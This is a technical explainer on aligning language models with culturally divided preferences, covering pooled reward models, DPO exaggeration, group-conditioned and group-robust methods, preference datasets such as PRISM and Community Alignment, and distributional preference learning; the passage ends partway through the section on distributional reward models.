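# Group-conditioned reward models and group-robust preference optimisation for cultural subpopulations

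## Why one reward model does not fit several cultures

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it so that its replies suit the people who read them. Much of this post-training relies on people comparing replies, and it makes the kind they prefer more likely. The standard method pools everyone's comparisons to train one reward model, which gives each reply a single score. When people disagree for reasons of culture or religion, a single score cannot be right for all of them, and it tends to reflect the preferences of whoever supplied most of the comparisons. Two families of methods address this problem. Group-conditioned reward models take information about a person's group as an input, while group-robust preference optimisation changes the goal of training to give the most weight to the worst-served group.

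### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors made these choices. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labelled only once, so the data does not show most of their disagreements.

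A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is a second network, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y). Developers fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(a person chooses y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The predicted probability p that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 90% for a gap of 2.2. The gap equals the log odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)).

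Fitting a reward model means minimising the log loss, which for a pair with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). This loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a share p choose the first. If the reward model assigns that choice a probability q, the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and setting the derivative to zero gives q = p. The best-fitting reward gap therefore predicts the first response with a probability equal to its overall vote share.

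The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who made the choice. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states an assumption that current work still makes, that every prompt and response has a single underlying human reward, fixed but unknown. The model allows for noise, since people sometimes pick the response with the lower reward, but it therefore treats a lasting disagreement between two groups the same way as indecision within a single population.

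### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model being tuned, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability π(y|x). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers look for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and the number β sets its strength. The problem has an exact solution:

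π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

So the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). When β is small, even a modest gap produces a very large factor. This pipeline is still in use, for example in the open post-training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), which includes a stage of reinforcement learning against one publicly available reward model, with no new human labels.

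Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution to express the reward through the policy, as β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a reward gap. Putting the result into the log loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

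−ln σ( β ln [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β ln [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Training then adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry assumption is still there, and so is the pooling.

### Two groups and a bereavement

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one that says healing takes time. In an invented case, 80% of the annotators belong to group A and choose the secular reply with probability 0.9. The other 20% belong to group B and choose the spiritual reply with probability 0.9.

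Across both groups, the secular reply wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to the pooled data gives a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, in its favour. Separate models would give a gap of ln 9, or about +2.20, for group A and −2.20 for group B. The pooled gap matches neither group's gap, nor their average weighted by group size, which is 1.32. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, and that DPO's policy instead follows the Borda count, a voting rule.

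If we now tune a policy against the pooled reward, starting from a reference policy that gives the two replies equally often, the optimal policy gives the secular reply 74% of the time with β = 1 and 89% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, it gives the spiritual reply about once in 35,000 times. Even if the reference policy had given the spiritual reply 99% of the time, the policy tuned with β = 0.1 would still favour the secular one by about 350 to 1. Everyone therefore almost always gets the secular reply, including the members of group B, nine in ten of whom would have chosen the spiritual one.

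The reward model has merged two populations, and the policy has then exaggerated the result. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) isolates the exaggeration, which can occur even when the reward model is perfect. With no penalty, the policy always gives the response the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. With the penalty, the policy reproduces the reward model's 74–26 split only if β = 1 and the reference policy is even between the replies. Real reference policies are seldom even. For pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's preference was very often close to 0 or 1. The amount of exaggeration also depends on the margin. At β = 0.1 and with an even reference policy, a 51–49 split would become only about 60–40.

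The reference policy may also already favour the majority's values. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts in English, and all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, while people's values varied widely within each of the five countries surveyed.

Exaggeration also shows up in trained models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups differ, such as the members of two parties. They built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and trained three base models using five sequences of post-training methods. On questions that the training data covered, every sequence left the models' answers more lopsided than the data. Sequences ending in DPO exaggerated more than those ending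 in Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method distinct from group-robust preference optimisation, which has the same initials. However, the shift was smaller on questions outside the training data, and when the models reasoned before answering, their answers changed roughly in proportion to the mixture.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A natural reply is that the reward model needs more comparisons. In the example, a million more would pin the vote share down more precisely at 74%, which is the trouble. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove the general version. The pooled log loss reaches its minimum at the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size, and the mismatch with any one group survives infinite data. They show that the distance between the pooled reward parameters and a group's own is at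 least

ε(1 − η)/(4D),

where η is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its choices are, and D is a bound on the size of the model's features. In the bereavement example ε is 0.8 for both groups, so ε(1 − η) comes to 0.16 for group A and 0.64 for group B. Those are exactly the distances from the pooled 0.74 to the groups' own 0.90 and 0.10. A second theorem carries the same quantity over to the tuned policy, as a lower limit on how far it falls short of the best policy for that group.

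In the bereavement example, the pooled reward model has an average log loss of 1.24 on group B's choices. This is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both options equal probability. A reward model fitted to group B alone has a loss of 0.33.

Changing the mix of annotators does not solve the problem. If group B supplied half the comparisons, the reward gap would be zero and the reward model would score both replies equally. If it supplied more than half, the model would favour group B's preferred reply over group A's. It is also hard to rebalance a model after training. Liu and colleagues gave models that already favoured one group a round of DPO on evenly balanced data, and the models changed little. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the supplied answers, did restore balance, but only in the sense that the model matched each group's majority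 equally often across many questions. On any one question, the model can still favour one group.

The data lack both a record of who is choosing and a way to work it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* proposed in 2022 that developers could condition models on the preferences of certain groups, but warned that it would be hard to decide whose preferences to include.

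### Three responses, and what each is aiming at

Researchers have responded in three main ways. The first is to represent the disagreement. In distributional preference learning, the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response, which distinguishes a reply that divides people from one that everybody finds middling. The second is to condition on who is asking, either through a group label or through a profile inferred from a few of the user's own choices, as *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) proposes. The third is to change the objective. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) proposes minimising the loss of the worst-off group. For a policy that starts out equally likely to give either bereavement reply and cannot tell the two groups apart,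 this would mean giving each reply half the time.

These methods do not all have the same goal, and the differences are usually described in terms from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model is *steerably* pluralistic if it faithfully reflects a given perspective or group when told to. It is *distributionally* pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as a given reference population would. It is *Overton* pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers. This last name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.

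A policy tuned hard on the pooled reward is none of these, because it gives everyone one answer. That answer need not be the majority's. A deliberately vague reply about finding comfort wherever you usually do might offend nobody and win many comparisons. An Overton reply would also be the same for everyone, but it would set out both the religious and the secular sources of comfort. A steerable model gives different people different replies.

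In the bereavement example, the chance that a person receives the reply they would have chosen is as follows.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always secular | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Distributional: secular 74% of the time, at random | 69% | 31% | 62% |
| Steered to the user's group | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The distributional policy matches the population exactly, but it serves the average person worse than always giving the majority's reply would, because it chooses replies without regard to who is asking. It is therefore a sensible aim for simulating a survey but a poor one for consoling somebody. The steered policy does best if it knows the user's group, but it still fails one person in ten because neither group is unanimous.

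Sorensen and colleagues note difficulties with each aim. An Overton model requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable and can slide into false balance, a distributional model requires a target population, and steering by broad attributes risks stereotyping. A model can also match the overall population while serving individual groups badly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size that choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two figures. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

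Ordinary post-training seems to move models away from at least two of the three aims. To measure distributional pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in particular countries, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. In nearly all their comparisons, the distance was larger after post-training. For Japan, it rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B.

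A developer could keep the pooled method and let users state what they want only if the model stays steerable, meaning that it can still give the view a user requests. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one end of a cultural-value scale, such as individualism against collectivism, and tested them as training went on. The favoured side soon took over the models' default answers, even on topics absent from the training questions. The models also became steadily worse at giving the opposite view when explicitly told to, which they had done well at the start. In all but a small share of failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Most of these runs used a unanimous training signal, which is harsher than an 80–20 split. A further round of training, only on recognising which answer expresses which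 view, restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged.

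## What counts as a cultural group, and what preference data show about it

Steering a model to the user's group, or protecting the group it serves worst, requires a list of groups. Most experiments use countries, which are easy to sample. But the preference data collected so far show wide disagreement within each country, and it is unclear from these data how much any group label helps predict one person's choices.

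### Why the groups are usually countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built from two cross-national opinion surveys. For each multiple-choice question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who picked each option. Researchers can put the same question to a model and compare its probabilities for the options with each country's shares. Durmus and colleagues score the match as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two, so a higher score means closer agreement.

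Recruiting by country is also easier, because polling firms and crowdwork sites can select people by where they live, and census data provide targets for age and gender. Other identities are harder to count. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta tried to balance their annotators by ethnicity, they found little or no official data for India, France and Italy, so they had to use proxies such as language or immigration status.

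A country's average can hide disagreement within it. On a GlobalOpinionQA question about whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 42% of Russians answered "acceptable" and about 31% "unacceptable". When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would answer, it assigned a 74% probability to "unacceptable" and less than 1% to "acceptable". They acknowledge that averaging within a country is a simplification, and that it is unclear what to do when its people disagree.

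Language does not match country either. When Durmus and colleagues asked the questions in Russian without naming a country, the model's answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. In Meta's survey of India, half the participants read the material in Hindi and half in English, so Indians who read neither could not take part.

Migrants can fall into different groups depending on whether researchers classify people by where they were born or where they live. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded both countries, but their main analysis of topics groups people by region of birth. Somebody born in Lagos and living in London counts as African in that analysis, but would count as British in a sample drawn by residence. Kirk and colleagues also let people describe their religion and ethnicity in their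 own words, because no fixed list covers how people identify themselves across cultures. They then sorted the answers by hand into broader categories for statistical analysis.

Mixed identities tend to disappear at that stage. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful-language ratings. To keep the number of categories manageable, they recoded combinations of races, and they removed annotators who had given more than one religion or sexuality.

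### Three datasets

| | GlobalOpinionQA | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did | Answered survey questions | Wrote prompts and rated models' replies | Chose the best of four replies |
| Size | 2,556 questions | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated replies | 233,319 comparisons |
| People | National survey samples, reported as country averages | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
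| Language | Questions in English | 99% English | 66% of comparisons not in English |

GlobalOpinionQA takes 2,203 of its questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in many countries. Respondents answered survey questions and did not choose between chatbot replies. The dataset can test whether a model reproduces a country's opinions, but using it to learn which replies people want means assuming that those preferences correlate with their survey answers.

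PRISM records people's ratings of actual model replies. Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about themselves, then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation.

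PRISM covers many countries but has few participants from most of them. Kirk and colleagues wanted at least 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, to match those countries' censuses. That left about 900 people for 33 other national studies, an average of fewer than 30 each, which is little data for the country-specific reward models that researchers have since trained on PRISM. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

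Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues collected in two waves in 2025, covers fewer countries than PRISM but has far more data from each person. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, against six in PRISM. Each PRISM prompt has one rater, but in Community Alignment at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same replies.

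Its annotators are not typical of their countries. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that auditors could check them. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and about 82% had at least a post-secondary degree. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

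### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey to find out whether people differ in the replies they want, as well as in their answers to pollsters. The polling firm YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the same five countries. Each sample was matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race.

The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or advice on public speaking. For 70% of the prompts, the replies varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress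 individual autonomy and tolerance. The remaining prompts concerned gender roles or individualism versus collectivism.

For each prompt, Llama-3.3-70B wrote several short replies from different standpoints. The researchers picked three by hand, one for each end of a dimension and one balanced between them, and added the model's default reply. Professionals translated everything into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose a favourite reply to each. A reply at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced reply 0.5 and a reply at the opposite end 0. A participant's position on a dimension was the average score of the replies they chose.

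In all five countries, people spread across all four combinations of values, with the largest concentration near the middle, and the distributions looked much alike. The same two dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey, but they explained little of the variation between countries for these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the original survey asked about God, abortion and national pride, while theirs asked about things like travel and writing help.

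Some of the spread within countries must be noise. The main analysis excludes default replies, which made up 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the prompts were evenly divided, each participant saw about seven per dimension, so a typical American's score is based on about three choices. Someone choosing at random among the remaining replies three times would score above the midpoint 37% of the time and below it equally often. The similarity between countries is more reliable evidence, because this kind of noise averages out over thousands of people and a large national difference would still have been visible.

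The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen, and its labels matched the researchers' in 80–91% of test cases. The English answers leaned so uniformly towards secular and self-expressive values that only 41% of people scored within the models' range, meaning at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

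The 41% figure is rough because it compares models' scores, which are averaged over many answers, with people's much noisier scores. It also seems to exclude the cases where people chose the default reply, which usually expressed the values that models favour. Including those cases shifted people's scores towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and scores on the scale from traditional to secular-rational values stayed balanced.

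### Nobody can choose a reply that is not on offer

This sameness among models damages the training data as well. Suppose that part of a person's reward depends on how traditional a reply is, so that

r(x, y) = w · v(y) + u(x, y),

where v(y) measures how traditional the reply is, w is how much the person values that, and u covers everything else. The reward gap between two replies is then

w · (v(y₁) − v(y₂)) + u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂).

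If the two replies are equally secular, v(y₁) equals v(y₂) and w drops out. A devout person and a committed atheist would then make the same choice, perhaps for the clearer or shorter reply, so even many such comparisons could not tell them apart. When the replies differ, the information one comparison gives about w grows with the square of the difference, so replies half as far apart are a quarter as informative. This problem affects group-conditioned reward models as much as pooled ones, because each group's w drops out in the same way.

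Developers usually get candidate replies by sampling from a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues checked sets of four such replies to their everyday prompts. Averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply on the traditional side, and 30% contained at least one on the survival side. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help.

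To increase coverage, Zhang and colleagues asked one model for all four replies in a single request, with the instruction that they should "represent diverse values". The model can then make each reply different from the ones before it. They call this method negatively correlated sampling. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither. Models can evidently write replies that reflect these values, but they seldom do so by default.

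To test whether the wider choice improves learning, Zhang and colleagues paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate replies: repeated samples from a single model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies from one model told to be diverse. A GPT-4o judge simulated an annotator who always prefers one particular value. The researchers tuned models on the judge's choices, then used the same judge to count how often the tuned model's replies expressed that value more than the original model's did. A result of 50% means tuning changed nothing. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, were as follows.

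| Value the annotator wants | One model, sampled repeatedly | 21 models | One model, told to be diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Adding 20 more models had much less effect than changing the instruction. PRISM's participants are unusually varied, but the replies it offered them were too similar to reveal these differences. Diverse candidates did not help in every case. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples instead of training it, diverse candidates were worse than PRISM's for teaching survival values (43% against 49%). The same judge supplied the preferences and graded the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a preference but not whether people would like the outcome.

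In Community Alignment, the first turn of each conversation offers three deliberately diverse replies and one default reply, and later turns offer four diverse replies. Coverage is still incomplete, since even with the new method, 40% of the candidate sets in the test had no traditional reply.

### Predicting one person from a group

Large differences between groups can still be a weak guide to individuals. GlobalOpinionQA includes a question on whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. In a sample with equal numbers of each, guessing "economy" for everybody would be right 62% of the time. Guessing the majority answer for each person's country would raise this to at most 71%. On the question about unmarried sex, about 31% of both Americans and Russians answered "unacceptable", so nationality doesn't help predict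 who gives that answer.

PRISM shows a similarly modest link between identity and behaviour. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion predicted which of 22 topics people raised. They found that 11% of these relationships were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For instance, Americans asked about abortion more often than people anywhere else. Model rankings also changed with region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama 7B fell seven among those in Asia. Some of this change is probably noise, since rankings were unstable even when based on 100 randomly chosen participants.

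The more direct tests use datasets in which people rate single texts for qualities such as offensiveness. These ratings are not preference pairs, but predicting them is close to a reward model's task, and each dataset records who gave which rating. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) is named after the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from a group's average. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), the 2023 study grouped raters of toxic comments by one attribute at a time, such as age, and gave each subgroup its own network layer. This predicted ratings no better than ignoring the attribute or assigning people to groups at random.

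A single attribute may be too crude, so Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined age, gender, race and education. They assembled 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, conversational safety and sentiment from 2,614 people, and trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the same kind of architecture as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's four attributes, a rater ID, or both.

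When the test used new texts but raters the model had already seen, the attributes improved predictions. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number barely improved them further. When the test used raters the model had never seen, the attributes barely helped.

To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. The gains were concentrated among the unique raters. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those attributes identify her, and the model can learn her personal habits from her other ratings without learning anything about people like her.

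Zhang and Çöltekin reached a more favourable conclusion in April 2026, partly using the same toxicity data as the 2023 study. They added political ideology, sexuality and other details to the rater profiles and combined all the attributes in one representation. During training, their method moves two raters' representations closer together when they agree about a text and further apart when they disagree. The F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.415 with the text alone to 0.725 on hate speech, and from 0.486 to 0.645 on toxicity. They attribute the 2023 study's failure to its use of single attributes and of separate network components that each had too little data.

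Two features of their design weaken the result. They split the data by text, so most of the raters in the test set had also appeared in training. For hate speech, the training set included 2,315 of the 2,316 raters. For toxicity, the published counts imply that at least two-thirds of the test raters were also in the training set. Richer profiles are also more likely to be unique, so the name-tag explanation could also explain these gains.

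The size of the improvement also depends on the text encoder. The main results use Sentence-BERT. With BERT or RoBERTa, the text-only model scored about 0.70 on hate speech and the full method about 0.71, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On toxicity, the full method still gained about 0.03 to 0.04. The text-only model was also trained on majority votes but tested on predicting individuals' labels.

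The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Orlikowski and colleagues tested four attributes on new people and found almost no benefit. Zhang and Çöltekin tested more attributes, mostly on people already in the training data, and found a benefit that ranged from slight to large. Neither tested whether detailed profiles help with new people, which a developer needs to know before asking a new user to fill in a form. Political ideology could plausibly help with new people, since it is more closely related to the judgement in question than age is. All the raters in the 2025 study lived in the United States, so it can't show how much knowing a rater's country would help.

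Group membership might matter only for certain texts. Maurer and colleagues tested for this with a regression that allows each rater a personal tendency to be harsh or lenient. Without that allowance, 50 ratings from one harsh rater can look like 50 independent pieces of evidence about a whole group. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some did in combination with the text. In one dataset, hateful words raised older raters' offensiveness ratings more than younger raters'. The method shrinks small effects towards zero, and that dataset had only 262 raters, so the analysis may have missed weak overall differences.

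If a group rates every reply half a point lower than other groups do, that difference cancels when its members compare two replies. A group label can therefore improve a reward model trained on preference pairs only where the group reacts differently from other groups to something that one reply has and the other lacks.

### Choosing whose feedback to use

Even if a label predicts individuals poorly, the choice of annotators can change the resulting model. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting different samples of PRISM participants pick one model for everybody. When only American men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample of the same size chose. When only White Americans chose, average satisfaction in the whole sample rose slightly, but non-White participants were worse off. No model suited a majority, and even the most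 popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite when shown beside three others.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on each group's feedback in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender, in English or German. An older model without safety training had written the replies, so many were objectionable. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating. The regression also included country, but the significant differences they report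 concern gender, age, politics and ethnicity.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to tune seven models of different sizes on equal amounts of feedback from each side of three divides. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. Models tuned on women's feedback were 3.5 points less toxic on a 100-point scale than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White raters' feedback scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black raters'. All three differences were statistically significant. They were also consistent with the ratings, since the groups that had found the original replies less toxic or more emotionally aware produced the models that scored worse on that quality.

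The differences were small compared with the effect of tuning, which lowered toxicity by 24 points when the researchers kept every rating. When they replaced each reply's ratings with the majority verdict, toxicity fell by only 16 points, so how they combined conflicting ratings mattered more than whether the raters were men or women. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because toxicity still fell by 23 points when they replaced each reply's ratings with their average.

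Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group. A model tuned on "women's feedback" or "conservative feedback" has therefore learned from mixed opinions, and treating the combined ratings as each member's view risks understating how much individuals differ.

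## Reward models that output a distribution instead of a score

Preference data often lack group labels, and a label may be a weak guide to what an individual prefers. Developers can still try to identify the replies people disagree about. Distributional preference learning (DPL) is designed to do this. It uses the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary training but gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score.

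### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proposed the method to address hidden context, which it defines as any information that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. When a developer pools everyone's comparisons, hidden context includes who made each choice, the instructions they were following, and any momentary lapse of judgement.

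They write a person's utility, meaning how much that person values a reply y, as u(y, z), where z stands for the hidden context. If people always choose the reply they value more, then y₁ beats y₂ in a share of comparisons

p(y₁, y₂) = P( u(y₁, z) > u(y₂, z) ),

where the probability runs over the different values of z and a tie counts as half a win.

Their central theorem shows that a standard reward model, trained with Bradley–Terry, ranks a fixed set of replies in exactly the order of their Borda counts. A reply's Borda count is its average share of wins against every reply in the set, counting a half for the comparison with itself. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give any reply any reward.

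The proof looks at the point where the loss reaches its minimum. There, the derivative with respect to each reply's reward is zero, and (leaving out a small regularisation term) this works out as

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ p(y, y′),

with both sums running over all the other replies y′. The left side is the number of opponents the model predicts y will beat, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data. A higher reward makes the left side larger, so the reply with the higher reward must also have the higher Borda count.

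Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. A company trains an admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

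Suppose that reading about the grant is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +20 to the other 20%. Leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, but the expected utility of including it, averaged over all customers, is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2. The Borda count measures how often people prefer a reply but not how much it matters to them.

With only two replies, ranking by Borda count is the same as majority voting. With three or more, it can go against both the majority and expected utility, as in this example from their proofs:

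| | Value to people | Expected utility | Share of wins | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% against reply 2, 60% against reply 3 | 0.57 |
| Reply 2 | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against reply 1, 90% against reply 3 | 0.60 |
| Reply 3 | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against reply 1, 10% against reply 2 | 0.33 |

Reply 1 has the highest expected utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But reply 2 receives the highest reward because people prefer it to reply 3 so often. Without reply 3 in the set, reply 1 would receive the highest reward. A reply's reward therefore depends partly on which other replies the annotators saw, which is another problem with the narrow range of candidates that models produce by default.

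The Borda order and the expected-utility order agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every reply. Occasional carelessness might add such noise, but a religious difference does not, because it changes how people value a prayer much more than how they value a recipe. The Borda count also prevents a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, because it in effect replaces each person's utility with the reply's rank among that person's alternatives. Annotators can still gain by misreporting what they prefer.

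Siththaranjan and colleagues use two small populations to prove that no algorithm can always recover expected utility from comparisons. Everyone in both populations values reply y₁ at 0. In the first, half the people value reply y₂ at +3 and half at −1, so the expected utility of y₂ is +1. In the second, half value y₂ at +1 and half at −3, so its expected utility is −1. In both populations, half the people prefer y₁ and half prefer y₂, so the comparison data are identical. Any algorithm must therefore rank the replies the same way for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

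### Two ways to output a distribution

DPL is meant to detect where hidden context affects preferences, though it does not recover the missing strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions by changing the reward model's final layer.

The mean-and-variance version has two outputs for each reply, the mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y) of a normal distribution. It predicts a choice by asking how often a score drawn from one reply's distribution would exceed a score drawn from the other's:

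P(y₁ over y₂) = Φ( (μ(y₁) − μ(y₂)) / √(s(y₁)² + s(y₂)²) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like σ. The loss for one pair is −ln of this probability, where y₁ is the chosen reply.

The categorical version outputs a probability for each of n evenly spaced scores (ten scores from 0 to 1 in their experiments). Its loss for a chosen reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ is

−ln Σᵢ Σⱼ P(score i | y⁺) · P(score j | y⁻) · w(i, j),

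where w(i, j) is 1 if score i is higher than score j, 0 if it is lower and ½ if they are equal. The double sum is again the chance that the chosen reply's score beats the rejected one's.

Anonymous comparisons can contain some information about the spread of a reply's scores, because a divisive reply has an unusual pattern of wins and losses against other replies. Suppose one reply is middling for everybody (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) and another divides people (mean 0, standard deviation 3). Each beats the other half the time. The middling reply wins 0.2% of comparisons against an excellent reply (mean 2, standard deviation 0.5) and 99.8% against a poor one (mean −2, standard deviation 0.5). The divisive reply wins about a quarter against the excellent reply and about three quarters against the poor one. Under Bradley–Terry, no single score for the divisive reply can fit those results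 if the excellent reply also beats the poor one almost every time.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt r-squared, a standard statistic for how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains:

r² = Var[μ(y)] / ( Var[μ(y)] + average of s(y)² ).

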